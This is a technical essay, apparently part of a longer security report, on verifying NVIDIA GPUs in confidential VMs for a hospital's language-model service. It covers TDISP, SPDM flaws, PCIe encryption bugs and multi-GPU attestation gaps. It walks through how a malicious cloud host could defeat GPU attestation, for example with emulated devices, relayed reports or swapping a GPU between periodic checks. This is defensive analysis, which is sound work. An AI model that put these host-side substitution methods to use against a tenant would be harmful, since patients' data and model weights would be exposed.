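NVIDIA's limits on the number of GPUs aren't a dependable defence. In *Use CC in multi-GPU system (with NvSwitch)*, a forum thread from the early-access period in 2023, a reply says that one VM can have several GPUs, which work independently and can't access one another's memory. By August 2025, NVIDIA's notes allowed only one GPU per VM in single-GPU mode, but called the limit temporary. More recently, a user in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption* reports a working system with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs on the 590 driver. The limit describes what NVIDIA supports in a given release,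 and the August notes don't explain what the driver does if a host adds an unprotected GPU anyway.

The hospital rents one GPU, so its VM image can refuse to start if it finds a second. The image should also ignore any device that the host attaches later. If the image has to allow other GPUs, the language model's settings should specify the GPU by an identifier that the start-up program has matched to the attested device, not by its position in CUDA's list. The relying party can confirm all of this from the CPU quote, as long as the quote covers the start-up program and the model's settings.

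## Checking GPUs that reach private memory directly

If a GPU could read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly, the VM wouldn't need bounce buffers, which are slow because software encrypts every transfer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured about 10 GB per second between a confidential VM and one B200. Adding CPU threads didn't help, since the encryption for each GPU runs on a single core. Gu and colleagues add that the extra copying makes it easier for developers to accidentally leave some data unprotected.

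An emulator that gets past the checks can also do more damage with direct access. With bounce buffers, it receives whatever the driver sends to the GPU, which for the hospital means the notes and the model's weights. With direct access, it could also read the VM's other secrets, such as the private key for the hospital's connection, and change the code the VM is running. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the CPU decrypts private memory for any device the VM has accepted.

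TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, defines how a device qualifies for direct access to private memory. Vendors also call the feature TEE-IO or Trusted I/O. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected environment such as a confidential VM.

### How a device becomes trusted

TDISP relies on one trusted manager in the CPU's firmware and another inside the device. On Intel servers, the CPU's manager is the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode and limits what the hypervisor can do to a confidential VM. The TDX module opens the SPDM session with the GPU under TDISP, whereas NVIDIA's driver inside the VM opens it when bounce buffers are used. The host still issues the commands and carries the messages, but it can't read or alter what the session encrypts.

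Intel (2025) describes the sequence in its specification for TDX Connect, the company's version of TDISP. For the hospital's VM, it would go like this:

1. The host asks the TDX module to connect to the GPU. The module runs the SPDM handshake, collects the GPU's certificates and signed measurements, and keeps a SHA-384 hash of them. The host stores a copy of the originals.
2. The module generates random 256-bit keys to encrypt the PCIe link. Writes, read requests and the answers to those requests each get one key per direction, six in all. The module sends them to the GPU through the SPDM session.
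3. The host attaches the GPU to the VM as an ordinary, untrusted device. The VM sees that the GPU supports TDISP and asks the host to bind it.
4. The module tells the GPU to lock its configuration. The host maps the GPU's registers and its access to the VM's memory, but both mappings are only "pending" and don't work yet.
5. The GPU reports its locked configuration. The host gives this report to the VM, along with the stored certificates and measurements.
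6. The VM hashes what it received, and the module confirms that the hashes match its own. The VM then checks the certificates, the measurements and the configuration.
7. The VM accepts both mappings and asks to start. The module tells the GPU to enter its running state, and direct access begins.

If anything alters the locked configuration after step 4, the GPU goes into an error state. In that state, it must not reveal the VM's data, and it rejects the VM's memory requests. To clear the error, the host has to unbind the GPU and bind it again.

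The PCI standard calls its link encryption Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). Intel uses the form that runs from the CPU's port to the GPU, so any switches in between forward packets they can't read. The module can replace the link keys while the GPU is running.

The published specification still contains an editor's query about whether attestation is the tenant's responsibility or the hypervisor's, but the rest of the text makes clear that it is the tenant's. The module checks only that the host delivered the evidence unchanged, and the VM decides whether that evidence describes a device it should trust.

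### Support from Intel, AMD, Arm and NVIDIA

AMD and Arm have their own versions of the same design.

| Version | Manager on the CPU side | What limits the device's access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX Connect | The TDX module | Address translation tables that only the module can write |
| AMD SEV-TIO | Firmware on AMD's security processor | A Secure Device Table in the IOMMU, which records each device's security attributes |
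| Arm device assignment | The Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that manages Arm's confidential VMs | Translation tables that the monitor controls |

To use any of them, the hospital needs support in the CPU, the hypervisor, the VM's kernel, the GPU's firmware and the GPU's driver. There is no public evidence that all of these work together. Intel built TDX Connect into its Xeon 6 processors but expected the surrounding software to be ready only later in 2025. In a security advisory that December, Intel (2025) said the first production release was still expected, with version 2.1 of the TDX module. Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0 extension* (2026), which covers the calls a VM uses to request these steps from the host, was still a work in progress in February 2026. Gu and colleagues report that Linux 6.19, released that month, had initial support for link encryption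 and device authentication, with the rest planned for later versions.

NVIDIA planned direct access for Blackwell. According to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for its 590 driver listed support only for bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. In the June 2026 benchmark, B200s still moved data through bounce buffers with the newer 595 driver. That test used TDX module 2.0.14, which is older than the release Intel had named, so it doesn't show what Blackwell can do with newer software. In their July 2026 draft, Kostal and colleagues list "CC-TDISP" among the modes in which a GPU can produce evidence, which suggests that NVIDIA is preparing for that mode.

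There is less evidence for AMD and Arm hardware. AMD's EPYC 9005 processors have link encryption, but there doesn't appear to be a published test of SEV-TIO with an NVIDIA GPU. Rezabek and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was no commercial hardware for Arm's confidential VMs. This matters for NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs because NVIDIA pairs many of them with its own Arm-based CPU, Vera, over a link that isn't PCIe. A successful test on an Intel server would not show how those systems behave.

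A customer in late 2026 should assume that a GPU uses bounce buffers unless the vendors list direct access for that exact combination of CPU, GPU and driver. If the hospital rented direct access, its policy should also require the purpose claim in the verifier's result to have the value for direct access.

### What TDISP does against each attack

| Attack | What stops it | What the VM or relying party must still check |
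|---|---|---|
| Emulated device | Nothing until step 6 | That the certificates lead to the VM's own copy of NVIDIA's root |
| Relayed report | The handshake in step 1 | That the module confirms the hashes, and that later measurements come from the same GPU |
| Changed mode | The lock in step 4 and the error state | That the measurements match the reference values, again after every new binding |
| Redirected access | The trusted translation tables and link encryption | That the GPU has really let go before the VM reuses its memory |

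#### An emulated device

An emulator with a home-made certificate can complete step 1, and the TDX module will keep an accurate hash of the emulator's evidence. The emulator fails only when the VM checks whether the certificate chain leads to NVIDIA's root, so a VM that treats the module's confirmation as proof of a genuine GPU would accept the emulator.

The host can't carry out this attack with software alone. The CPU accepts requests for private memory only if they arrive over the link as encrypted packets, with a marker bit showing that they come from a trusted device, so the attacker would need a custom card in the PCIe slot. A company that owns the server could obtain such a card.

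#### A relayed report

TDISP's biggest improvement over today's design is its defense against relays, because the hospital no longer depends on NVIDIA's driver to match the session key with the key that signed the report.

Under TDISP, the module fetches the certificates, runs the key exchange and collects the measurements in one sequence. An emulator could return a genuine GPU's certificates, but that GPU doesn't sign a key exchange containing the emulator's Diffie-Hellman value, so the key exchange fails.

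The host could also forward the whole session untouched to a GPU in another building. That GPU would receive the link keys, so the device in the local slot couldn't produce packets that the CPU accepts.

The evidence from step 1 may be weeks old, because the host can connect the GPU long before the hospital's VM exists and reuse the stored copy for every VM. Intel notes that the GPU may also receive new firmware during the session. The VM can therefore send its own nonce, and the GPU signs new measurements together with it. In Intel's description, the VM authenticates this evidence by checking the signature against the device's certificate. This must be the certificate the VM accepted in step 6. If the VM accepts any valid NVIDIA certificate that arrives with the measurements, the host can relay evidence from another GPU.

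#### A changed mode

The lock prevents the host from reconfiguring the GPU's interface after the VM has inspected it, but it doesn't ensure that the original configuration was good. The interface report in step 5 covers details such as the GPU's position on the bus and its register ranges, so the VM still has to compare the GPU's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values to rule out developer mode.

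The host can also attempt a downgrade before step 3 by hiding the GPU's TDISP support, which the VM detects through PCI configuration space that the host controls. The VM can then refuse the GPU or fall back to bounce buffers with all of the earlier checks. However, if the host attaches the GPU as an ordinary device and the driver no longer encrypts in software because it expects the link to do so, data goes into shared memory in plaintext. The driver should query the TDX module for the GPU's state instead of inferring it from what the host shows.

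Intel lets each device vendor decide how the VM finds out that the GPU has entered the error state, which makes errors harder to notice than they should be. After an error, the VM may ask the host to bind the GPU again, but it has to repeat all of step 6 because the host could offer a different device.

#### Redirected access

For trusted requests, TDX Connect replaces the host's address tables with ones that only the TDX module can write. Once the VM accepts the GPU, the module links these tables to the ones that translate the VM's own private addresses. The GPU and the VM then reach the same page from the same address, and the host can't point the GPU at a different page. The module also makes the host clear old cached translations before it can take back a page, and it assigns each interface to only one VM at a time.

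Address Translation Services lets some devices cache address translations and send requests with addresses they have already translated. A dishonest device could invent such an address and skip the translation tables. Intel writes that the TDX module may allow this feature for devices built into the processor but block it for external cards that lack another form of control.

When the hospital's software asks the host to unbind the GPU, the host can report that it has done so but leave the GPU connected. If the VM then reuses the memory for something else, the GPU can still read and write it. Intel therefore tells the VM to confirm the GPU's state with the module before reusing the memory.

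Intel's design also lets a confidential VM contain smaller VMs and assign the GPU to just one of them. The outer layer controls which memory each inner VM can reach, and the GPU has the same limits as the VM it is assigned to. The hospital could keep its connection key in a different inner VM from the language model, so that a wrongly accepted GPU wouldn't expose the key. This would take more engineering than most customers want to do, but it would limit the extra damage a bad GPU can cause when it reaches private memory directly.

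### Whether the CPU quote names the GPU

The hospital can't identify the GPU from the quote, even though the CPU's own firmware has now opened the session and holds a hash of the GPU's evidence. Kostal and colleagues list the values that a verifier reads from TDX evidence, including measurements of the VM and of the TDX module, and none of them identifies an attached device. The module uses its hash of the GPU's evidence only to respond to the VM.

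In *Binding TDISP Platform Attestation Reports for Confidential VMs*, a talk at the Linux Security Summit, Trikalinou (2025) of Microsoft pointed out that there is no standard way to prove that a TDISP report and a CPU report came from the same VM. An attacker could present an old TDISP report with evidence from a VM that doesn't have the device, and a relying party might release secrets that it would otherwise withhold. Trikalinou proposed a solution that uses a small area of protected storage in a TPM.

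The two parts of the GPU's evidence also give a remote customer different degrees of assurance. The GPU signs its measurements, so the hospital can verify them no matter how they arrive. Intel chose to pass on the signed record because a compromised component handling the session inside the GPU could otherwise forge the values. The interface report is unsigned and travels through the SPDM session. Only the TDX module can confirm that it is intact, so the hospital has to rely on the VM for it.

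Until a standard exists, software in the VM can make the link itself. With *n* as the hospital's nonce, *K* as the public key for its connection, *D* as the hash of the device's certificates and measurements, and *I* as the hash of the interface report, the client could write

report data = SHA-512(*n* ‖ *K* ‖ *D* ‖ *I*)

and send the original documents with the quote. The hospital would recompute the hash and check the documents. This is simpler than the version for bounce buffers, because the client no longer has to supply the GPU's session key separately. The module has already tied the certificates in *D* to the session.

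The hospital still has to know from the image's measurement that the client asks the module to confirm *D* and *I* first. If the TDX module put the hashes into the CPU's signed report, the hospital wouldn't need to trust the image for this.

### A stolen CPU key

A stolen CPU key still defeats the scheme. An attacker who can forge quotes, as in TEE.fail, doesn't need to run a TDX module. The attacker's own program can open the SPDM session with a genuine GPU, deliver link keys, lock the interface and start it. In Intel's sequence the GPU presents a certificate but the CPU doesn't, so the GPU can't check whether it is connected to a real TDX module.

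The attacker might not need that much. A rented GPU can sign measurements together with the hospital's nonce, and the attacker can invent the unsigned interface report, then put a matching hash of both in the forged quote. Making the CPU authenticate itself to the GPU would help only if the CPU used a key that the attacker hadn't stolen. A list of approved machines remains the better defence against attackers who don't control a machine on the list.

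TDISP also puts new secrets in memory, where an interposer might read them. The TDX module keeps the encryption state of the SPDM session in memory pages that the host reserves for it. A host that recovered the session's keys with a memory-bus interposer like the one in TEE.fail could read the link keys as the module delivered them, then decrypt traffic on the PCIe link. This attack does not appear to have been demonstrated, and a host with that equipment could also attack the VM's memory directly.

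### Formal analyses of SPDM

TDISP sends its commands and the link keys through SPDM, so a flaw in SPDM could undermine both. *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) uses the Tamarin prover to examine version 1.2 of the standard. The paper builds four separate models, one for device attestation and one each for sessions set up with certificates, with preinstalled public keys and with a preinstalled shared secret key. The attacker in the models can read, drop and alter every message, as a host that carries all the traffic could. Tamarin proved the main security properties in each model.

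A real device may support several of these modes at once. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, therefore put them all into one model. It has 71 rules, and its longest proof took 261 steps, compared with 53 in the earlier work. Tamarin found an attack that the separate models couldn't contain:

1. An attacker with no keys connects to a device and starts a key exchange in certificate mode.
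2. The device replies with its Diffie-Hellman value and signature, and both sides compute the same secrets. This is normal, since the device doesn't yet know who is calling.
3. The attacker ends the handshake with the closing message from shared-key mode.
4. The device accepts it and concludes that the caller has proved knowledge of the shared key.

Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, which NVIDIA's driver also uses. DMTF, the industry body that maintains SPDM, registered the flaw as a critical vulnerability, scored 9.0 out of 10. The researchers proposed a fix and proved that the corrected protocol authenticates both parties in every mode. DMTF added the fix to the standard and to libspdm.

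This flaw lets a caller deceive the device about who is calling, so it would not have let an emulator pose as the hospital's GPU. In Intel's sequence, the device doesn't authenticate the caller anyway. The flaw is more serious for equipment that uses shared keys to decide who may control it.

The proofs also don't rule out relays. One property they establish is measurement integrity, which means that if someone receives measurements under a device's key, the device with that key sent them. A report relayed from a GPU in another rack satisfies this property, because that GPU did send it. Protection against relays comes from how the TDX module combines the measurements with the session, which the model doesn't cover.

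No formal analysis of TDISP itself appears to have been published. The work on SPDM is a good reason to do one, because SPDM's modes were insecure in combination even though each had been proven secure separately. TDISP combines SPDM with delivering link keys, locking the device and having the VM accept it. The host carries every message, so it can try to delay or reorder them.

### Flaws in PCIe link encryption

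On 9 December 2025, PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains the PCI standards, disclosed three flaws that Intel employees had found in the IDE specification. Because the flaws are in the specification, products from several companies could share them. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) describes how each flaw works.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | What it could mean for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
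| Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612) | An attacker can replay or reorder encrypted packets without detection | The VM or GPU works on stale data |
| Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613) | A new read request reuses the tag of one that timed out, so a late answer can match the wrong request | Data reaches the wrong VM |
| Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614) | Old writes survive when the host moves a device from one VM to another | A write from the previous binding lands in the hospital's memory |

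None of the three reveals the link keys, and none of the public notices describes a working attack. The three still matter for substitution because two of them can let data reach the wrong VM even when every device is genuine and every certificate is valid.

The vendors rated all three flaws as low severity, at 1.8 out of 10 on the current scale. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they did so because an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the computer's PCIe interface. That rating makes sense for a company that runs its own servers, but the hospital's attacker is the host, which has this access from the start. Intel's advisory names privileged system software as the adversary. PCI-SIG warned that the flaws could let an attacker "breach isolation between trusted execution environments", which TDISP is supposed to prevent.

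CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) lists Intel and AMD as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, received no answer from many other companies, including Arm and most of the large cloud providers. A server with NVIDIA GPUs can still be affected, because the CPU is at the other end of the link. The affected processors are Intel's Xeon 6 with performance cores and AMD's EPYC 9005, which a customer would need for direct access.

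PCI-SIG issued a correction to the specification and a draft change that detects more kinds of reordering, which it plans to include in versions 6.5 and 7.1. CERT/CC cautions that operating systems and applications may not notice these faults, so operators can't rely on the VM to catch them while it runs. Intel recommends its first production release of TDX Connect as an additional defence against delayed writes, and refers operators to separate guidance for the other two flaws.

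The hospital can enforce part of Intel's guidance. The quote includes the security version of the TDX module, so the hospital can set its policy to refuse any server with a module older than that release. The hospital would have to ask the cloud company whether it has followed the rest, and a dishonest host could falsely say that it had.

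## Covering every GPU and every later change

So far the hospital has checked one GPU at one moment. Suppose it moves to a model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take 140 GB, more than an H100's 80 GB of memory, so the hospital rents a whole server with eight H100s. A result can look complete when it covers only some of those GPUs, and even a result that covers all eight can be out of date an hour later.

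### One good report, eight times

The simplest attack on a group of GPUs uses one correctly configured GPU to produce the reports for all of them. The host puts one H100, G1, into the right mode and leaves the other seven unprotected. When the hospital's client asks for eight reports, the host gets all of them from G1. Each report has a valid signature, matching measurements and the right nonce.

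In Intel's sample token, both GPUs have the same nonce, so the host could submit one report eight times. A separate nonce for each GPU wouldn't help, because the host could send all eight nonces to G1. In both cases, the verifier can detect the substitution from the repeated `ueid`, which identifies the individual GPU.

A policy that checks only the summary result would miss a duplicated or missing GPU. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs in a request and returns a single true-or-false result for all of them, which it calls the primary field to check. NVIDIA defines that field only as the success or failure of the overall attestation. Neither company describes it as a test that the GPUs are all different or that none is missing, and seven good reports would presumably produce "true" just as eight would.

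The hospital therefore needs to check the number of reports, the identifiers, and whether the GPUs that reported are the ones the VM uses.

| What the host presents | Number is eight | Identifiers all differ | Same GPUs as the VM uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1's report eight times | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Seven good reports and nothing from the eighth GPU | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Eight good reports, with a ninth GPU in the VM | Passes | Passes | Fails |
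| Eight good reports from another server | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last column catches everything, but only software inside the VM can run that test. It has to match each GPU's session key with the key that signed the report, one device at a time. Comparing the reports with the driver's list of GPU names is weaker, since an emulator can give the driver any name. The hospital can run the other two tests itself, from the token. In Rego they take a few lines:

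```
count(input.nvgpu.claim_details) == 8
count({d.ueid | some d in input.nvgpu.claim_details}) == 8
every d in input.nvgpu.claim_details { d.dbgstat == "disabled" }
```

The second line collects the identifiers into a set, which drops duplicates, so G1's eight copies count as one. The third line needs `every`. Intel tells customers to access the claims through `claim_details[gpu_key]`, and if nothing ties `gpu_key` to a particular GPU, Rego accepts the rule when any one GPU satisfies it, even if the other seven have debugging enabled.

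Prem, which sells confidential AI inference, has put some of this into a product. Its verifier runs on the customer's side. It rejects duplicate GPU identities, requires the set of GPUs to match NVIDIA's signed overall result, and accepts or rejects the set as a whole. But Prem's documentation doesn't mention an expected number of GPUs, and it treats GPU evidence as optional, so a customer should find out what happens when a GPU sends no evidence.

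### Where the expected number comes from

The hospital has to supply the expected number of GPUs from its own order, because a tool that counts the GPUs in the VM counts only those the host chose to attach.

On Hopper, a verifier should expect eight GPU reports from a multi-GPU server in Protected PCIe mode, because that mode works only with all eight GPUs in one VM. For Blackwell, Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, lists secure configurations of one, two, four or eight GPUs, so four reports from a B200 server may be a complete set or half of one.

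Honest hosts will sometimes fail this test. In the forum thread *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA PPCIe*, a user passed eight H20s, a Hopper variant, and four switches to a VM, and only four of the GPUs started. Changing the rule from "exactly eight" to "at least four" would let this VM pass, but it would also let a host deliberately keep four GPUs out of the evidence while the VM goes on using them.

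Coverage also depends on the client software. According to Intel, its C client stops with an error if any GPU in the system has an unsupported architecture. Its Go client collects evidence from every supported GPU, and the documentation doesn't mention an error for the rest. If the Go client skips unsupported GPUs, a host could add an older GPU that never appears in the token.

### Extra devices that aren't GPUs

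Counting GPUs doesn't catch an extra device that isn't a GPU. The security firm Trail of Bits found a case of this when it audited Meta's system for running AI features on WhatsApp messages, which uses AMD's confidential VMs with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high severity.

The pre-launch audit found, among other problems, that the VM's measurement left out the host-supplied ACPI tables. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to define fake devices and read users' messages and encryption keys while the attestation report remained valid. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that verifies the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement.

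A hospital could go further and have its measured image keep a list of every device it expects, including network cards and disks, and refuse to start if it finds anything else.

### How switches reveal the connections

The GPUs in these servers exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, through chips called NVSwitches. The switches have their own certificates and signed reports. A GPU's result can list its switches. According to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's result can include the identifiers of the switch and the GPUs it connects to.

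In an eight-GPU Hopper server, every GPU connects to all four switches. The verifier can therefore check that:

- all eight GPUs list the same four switches
- those four identifiers belong to the four switches that reported
- all four switches list the same eight GPUs

If the host replaced one report with one from a GPU in another server, that GPU would list different switches. If the host kept a GPU out of the VM, the switches would still list eight GPUs when only seven had reported. Catching this is useful because the missing GPU may still be on the same network as the others, under the host's control.

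The topology check has gaps. NVIDIA marks these claims as optional, and version 2.0 doesn't have them. The GPU's claims also don't include its own interface identifier, so a verifier can match the switches by identifier but can only count the GPUs connected to them. A complete set of twelve reports from another intact server would also pass, because those twelve devices do belong together. Topology only ties the GPUs to one another, so the verifier still needs the session keys to tie them to the hospital's VM.

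NVIDIA supplies a tool that, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, counts the GPUs and switches, checks that each is configured for confidential computing, attests the GPUs, attests the switches, checks the topology, and then sets the ready state. In the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. The hospital chooses neither nonce, so it has to rely on the measured image to know that the tool ran. The hospital also can't add its own rules, because the tool's policies are fixed, so any check for the expected number of devices has to go in the program that calls the tool.

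### Traffic between the GPUs

When a language model runs across eight GPUs, they exchange partial results for every word it generates, and those results can reveal the prompt. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs protect this traffic differently.

NVIDIA originally treated NVLink as untrusted. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)* explains that in confidential mode the copy engines have to encrypt data crossing the link and decrypt it at the other end, which slows some workloads. Protected PCIe instead trusts NVLink and sends data over it in plaintext.

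A user in the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* asks whether a physical attacker could read that data. The reply is yes, but NVLink analysers are hard to obtain, and the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might cause errors the customer would notice. The reply describes the mode as an explicit trade of security for speed.

That is a reasonable trade-off for a guarded data centre. It suits Manifold's marketplace less well, because Patidar and colleagues assume the attacker has full physical control of the machine. Their system launches its VMs with the GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which they list as the defence against someone inspecting GPU memory. On an H100 server, this mode leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted on a board the attacker owns. Tapping that traffic would be hard, but none of the threats they exclude covers it.

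Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption* says the encrypted link runs at or near the speed of the unencrypted one, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured a larger slowdown on four B200s. Direct copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth, and the delay for small writes rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. A hospital that worries about physical access and needs several GPUs should still prefer Blackwell.

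The composite token format from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA doesn't cover this kind of workload yet. Kostal and colleagues assume that each GPU keeps any secrets it receives to itself, and that GPUs don't share confidential data over links such as NVLink. But when a model is split across eight GPUs, they share confidential data constantly. A token in this format could show the hospital that all eight GPUs passed attestation, but not that the traffic between them is protected.

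### Hot-plugging, resets and reassignment

The host still controls the hardware after the check. It can reset a GPU, give it to another customer, or attach a new one while the VM is running (hot-plugging).

A reset is the easiest of these to detect, because it ends the session and the driver's next message fails. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that once the GPU has loaded its firmware, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. An old GPU report therefore still accurately describes the firmware as long as its session keeps working. If the session breaks, the report can no longer be relied on, even if the same GPU reconnects immediately.

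| Event | Old session | What the VM should do |
|---|---|---|
| The host resets a GPU | Ends | Attest again before using a new session |
| The host swaps a GPU for another | Ends, because the new device lacks the keys | Treat the new device as unknown and check the whole set again |
| The host gives a GPU to another VM | Ends, because the GPU needs a reset first | Stop, because the set is no longer the one the hospital approved |
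| The driver inside the VM reloads | Ends | Attest again |
| The host hot-plugs an extra GPU | Continues | Refuse the device |

Only hot-plugging leaves the existing sessions intact. The original eight GPUs keep working, no message fails, and the old token still looks valid, so nothing prompts the VM to check again. If CUDA's device list changes when a program restarts, the program may send its data to the new device.

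Kostal and colleagues deal with this by assuming a fixed set of devices. The VM gets its GPUs at deployment and keeps them for life, hot-plugging "must be blocked", and any change requires full re-attestation. The reason is that a token records the state when the verifier collected the evidence and can't update itself. If the set changed, the old token would go on vouching for the previous one until it expired. In the draft's sample token, that would take eight hours:

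1,764,738,781 − 1,764,709,981 = 28,800 seconds

Intel's sample composite token, by contrast, lasts five minutes. The eight-hour lifetime is only illustrative, but a team that copied it would be accepting any changes made during that time.

The draft doesn't specify who blocks new devices. It can't be the host, so the VM has to refuse them itself. On Linux, the image can omit PCI hot-plug support, or turn off automatic PCI driver loading once the expected GPUs have started. With bounce buffers, a device without a driver can reach only shared memory, where the hospital's data should already be encrypted.

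A fixed set is less convenient. If one of the eight GPUs fails, the hospital has to shut the VM down and start a new one instead of swapping the failed GPU. For a service that summarises notes, that means a few minutes of downtime.

### What a check every 72 minutes can do

Many operators repeat the check on a schedule. Manifold repeats it about every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day. If any part of the evidence fails, the system immediately marks the server offline and moves its work to other servers. Payments to the server's owner are also calculated per interval.

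Suppose the VM's software has a flaw: when a session breaks, it opens a new one with whatever device it finds and reloads the model without checking the GPU. The host waits for a successful check and then swaps in its own device, with the next check 72 minutes away. The time needed to copy the 140 GB of weights depends on the PCIe rate, and the Blackwell benchmark measured several rates on B200s.

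| Transfer | Rate | Time for 140 GB | Copies possible in 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing off | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 seconds | About 1,600 |
| Encrypted, in a test of transfer sizes | About 10 GB/s | 14 seconds | About 310 |
| Encrypted, in a separate comparison | 3.5 GB/s | 40 seconds | 108 |

The first rate is the best case for the attacker, because a confidential VM would still have to copy the data into shared memory. Even at the slowest rate, the host has the whole model in 40 seconds, with more than 71 minutes left before the next check. It could then reattach the genuine GPU, and that check might pass because the report does not record what happened in between.

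Checking at random times would make it harder for the host to hide the swap, but it wouldn't protect the model. Shorter intervals wouldn't either. Prem's software attests before it sends a request and then reuses the result for 30 seconds, an interval 144 times shorter than Manifold's. At 10 GB per second, a link carries 300 GB in that time, twice the size of the model. The hospital's notes are even smaller, and in the benchmark, 4 KB took about 30 microseconds to reach the GPU.

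Prem's approach is also better because the check happens before any data is sent, so a server that has already failed receives none. Trail of Bits recommended similar timing for WhatsApp. Before the audit, the server's attestation report contained nothing chosen by the client, so someone who had once stolen a report and its connection keys could have reused them indefinitely from any machine. Meta now includes the random number from each client's TLS handshake in the report, so every connection needs its own report.

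For GPUs, the corresponding event is a new SPDM session. Whenever one begins, the program that sets the ready state should run the full check on all eight GPUs before any data moves. A simpler rule is to shut down the VM when a session ends unexpectedly and have the key service release the model's key again only after a new VM passes the check. Either rule stops the swap in the example, because the substitute device never receives the weights.

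Periodic checks are still worth running because some changes don't break a session. NVIDIA might revoke a GPU's certificate, or withdraw its approval of a firmware version after someone finds a flaw. The GPU keeps working, and only a new check against current revocation data will reveal the problem. The right interval depends on how many notes the hospital is willing to send between checks. At 500 notes an hour, a 72-minute interval means that up to 600 notes could go to a GPU that NVIDIA no longer vouches for.

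## Testing a deployment against substitution

A correctly configured GPU passes even a verifier that checks too little, so the hospital learns little from seeing its own VM approved. A reviewer has to find out how the service responds to bad evidence.

### The CENSUS evaluation of Google Cloud

In April 2025 CENSUS, a Greek security company, published its tests of early-access Google Cloud VMs with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how much of such a VM a customer could verify. Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS linked the CPU and GPU checks itself:

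1. The client sends a nonce. A server program in the VM creates a certificate and puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate in the report data of a CPU quote.
2. The client verifies the quote and compares its measurements, nonce and certificate hash with the values it expects.
3. The client connects over HTTPS and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
4. The server picks a second nonce, checks that the GPU is in full confidential mode and ready, and attests it.
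5. The client validates the resulting NVIDIA token, applies its own policy, and uploads the workload over the same connection.

Steps 1 to 3 show that the GPU token came through the VM that the quote describes. The client doesn't choose the GPU's nonce, so it relies on the server program to get fresh evidence from the right GPU.

| Evidence | What CENSUS confirmed | What it had to take on trust |
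|---|---|---|
| Signature on the CPU quote | Valid, using certificates from Intel's public service | Intel, which CENSUS says could derive a platform's key and sign a false quote |
| Intel's program that signs quotes | CENSUS rebuilt it from source and got the same measurement | That Intel's public source has no flaw |
| TDX module | Its measurement appears in the quote | The module itself, because Intel offered no way to reproduce that measurement |
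| VM firmware | The measurement matched, using a Google tool | The firmware's contents, because Google hadn't published the source |
| Kernel and boot settings | The measurement matched exactly for an image that CENSUS built | The register for firmware settings, which CENSUS didn't calculate in advance |
| GPU report | NVIDIA's service verified it | NVIDIA's judgement and the driver that fetched the report |

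The driver is the weak point. CENSUS installed it with a script at first boot, after the CPU had measured the kernel, and the registers for software loaded later stayed at zero in its image test. An altered driver would probably not have changed the quote. CENSUS recommends covering the driver with a disk check such as dm-verity, but doesn't report using one in its tests.

CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's verification service and reported it to Intel without publishing the details. CENSUS advises customers to compare the service's token with the original quote, since otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware.

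The CENSUS evaluation shows that the normal sequence works on an honest host. As a customer, CENSUS didn't control the hypervisor, so it couldn't put the GPU in the wrong mode or present another GPU's report. The results therefore don't show whether its chain of checks would have caught a relay.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's AI service

Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system didn't verify its GPUs. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) lists this as the last of its 28 findings and rates it high severity. The VMs that ran the language models used `nvidia-smi` to enable confidential mode but never requested or checked a GPU report. In the auditors' example, a Meta engineer installs a malicious device that poses as a confidential GPU, records the messages, and passes the work to a real GPU with confidential mode off.

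The auditors recommended using NVIDIA's verification library and building the expected reference values and root certificate into the software. Meta now checks the reports from GPUs and switches before the main service starts. At the last fix review, the reference values were part of the VM image, and Meta still planned to add revocation checks. Until it does, a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has revoked would still pass. Hess and colleagues also recommended a separate review of GPU attestation once Meta had finished implementing it.

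NCC Group, another security company, audited the same service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a VM that uses NVIDIA's software to confirm that its GPU is genuine. They note that NVIDIA hasn't published the details of how its attestation works and that GPU revocation wasn't yet running. Their only finding about GPU attestation was that Meta's diagrams left out the network connection to NVIDIA's service. Meta fixed this by documenting the connection.

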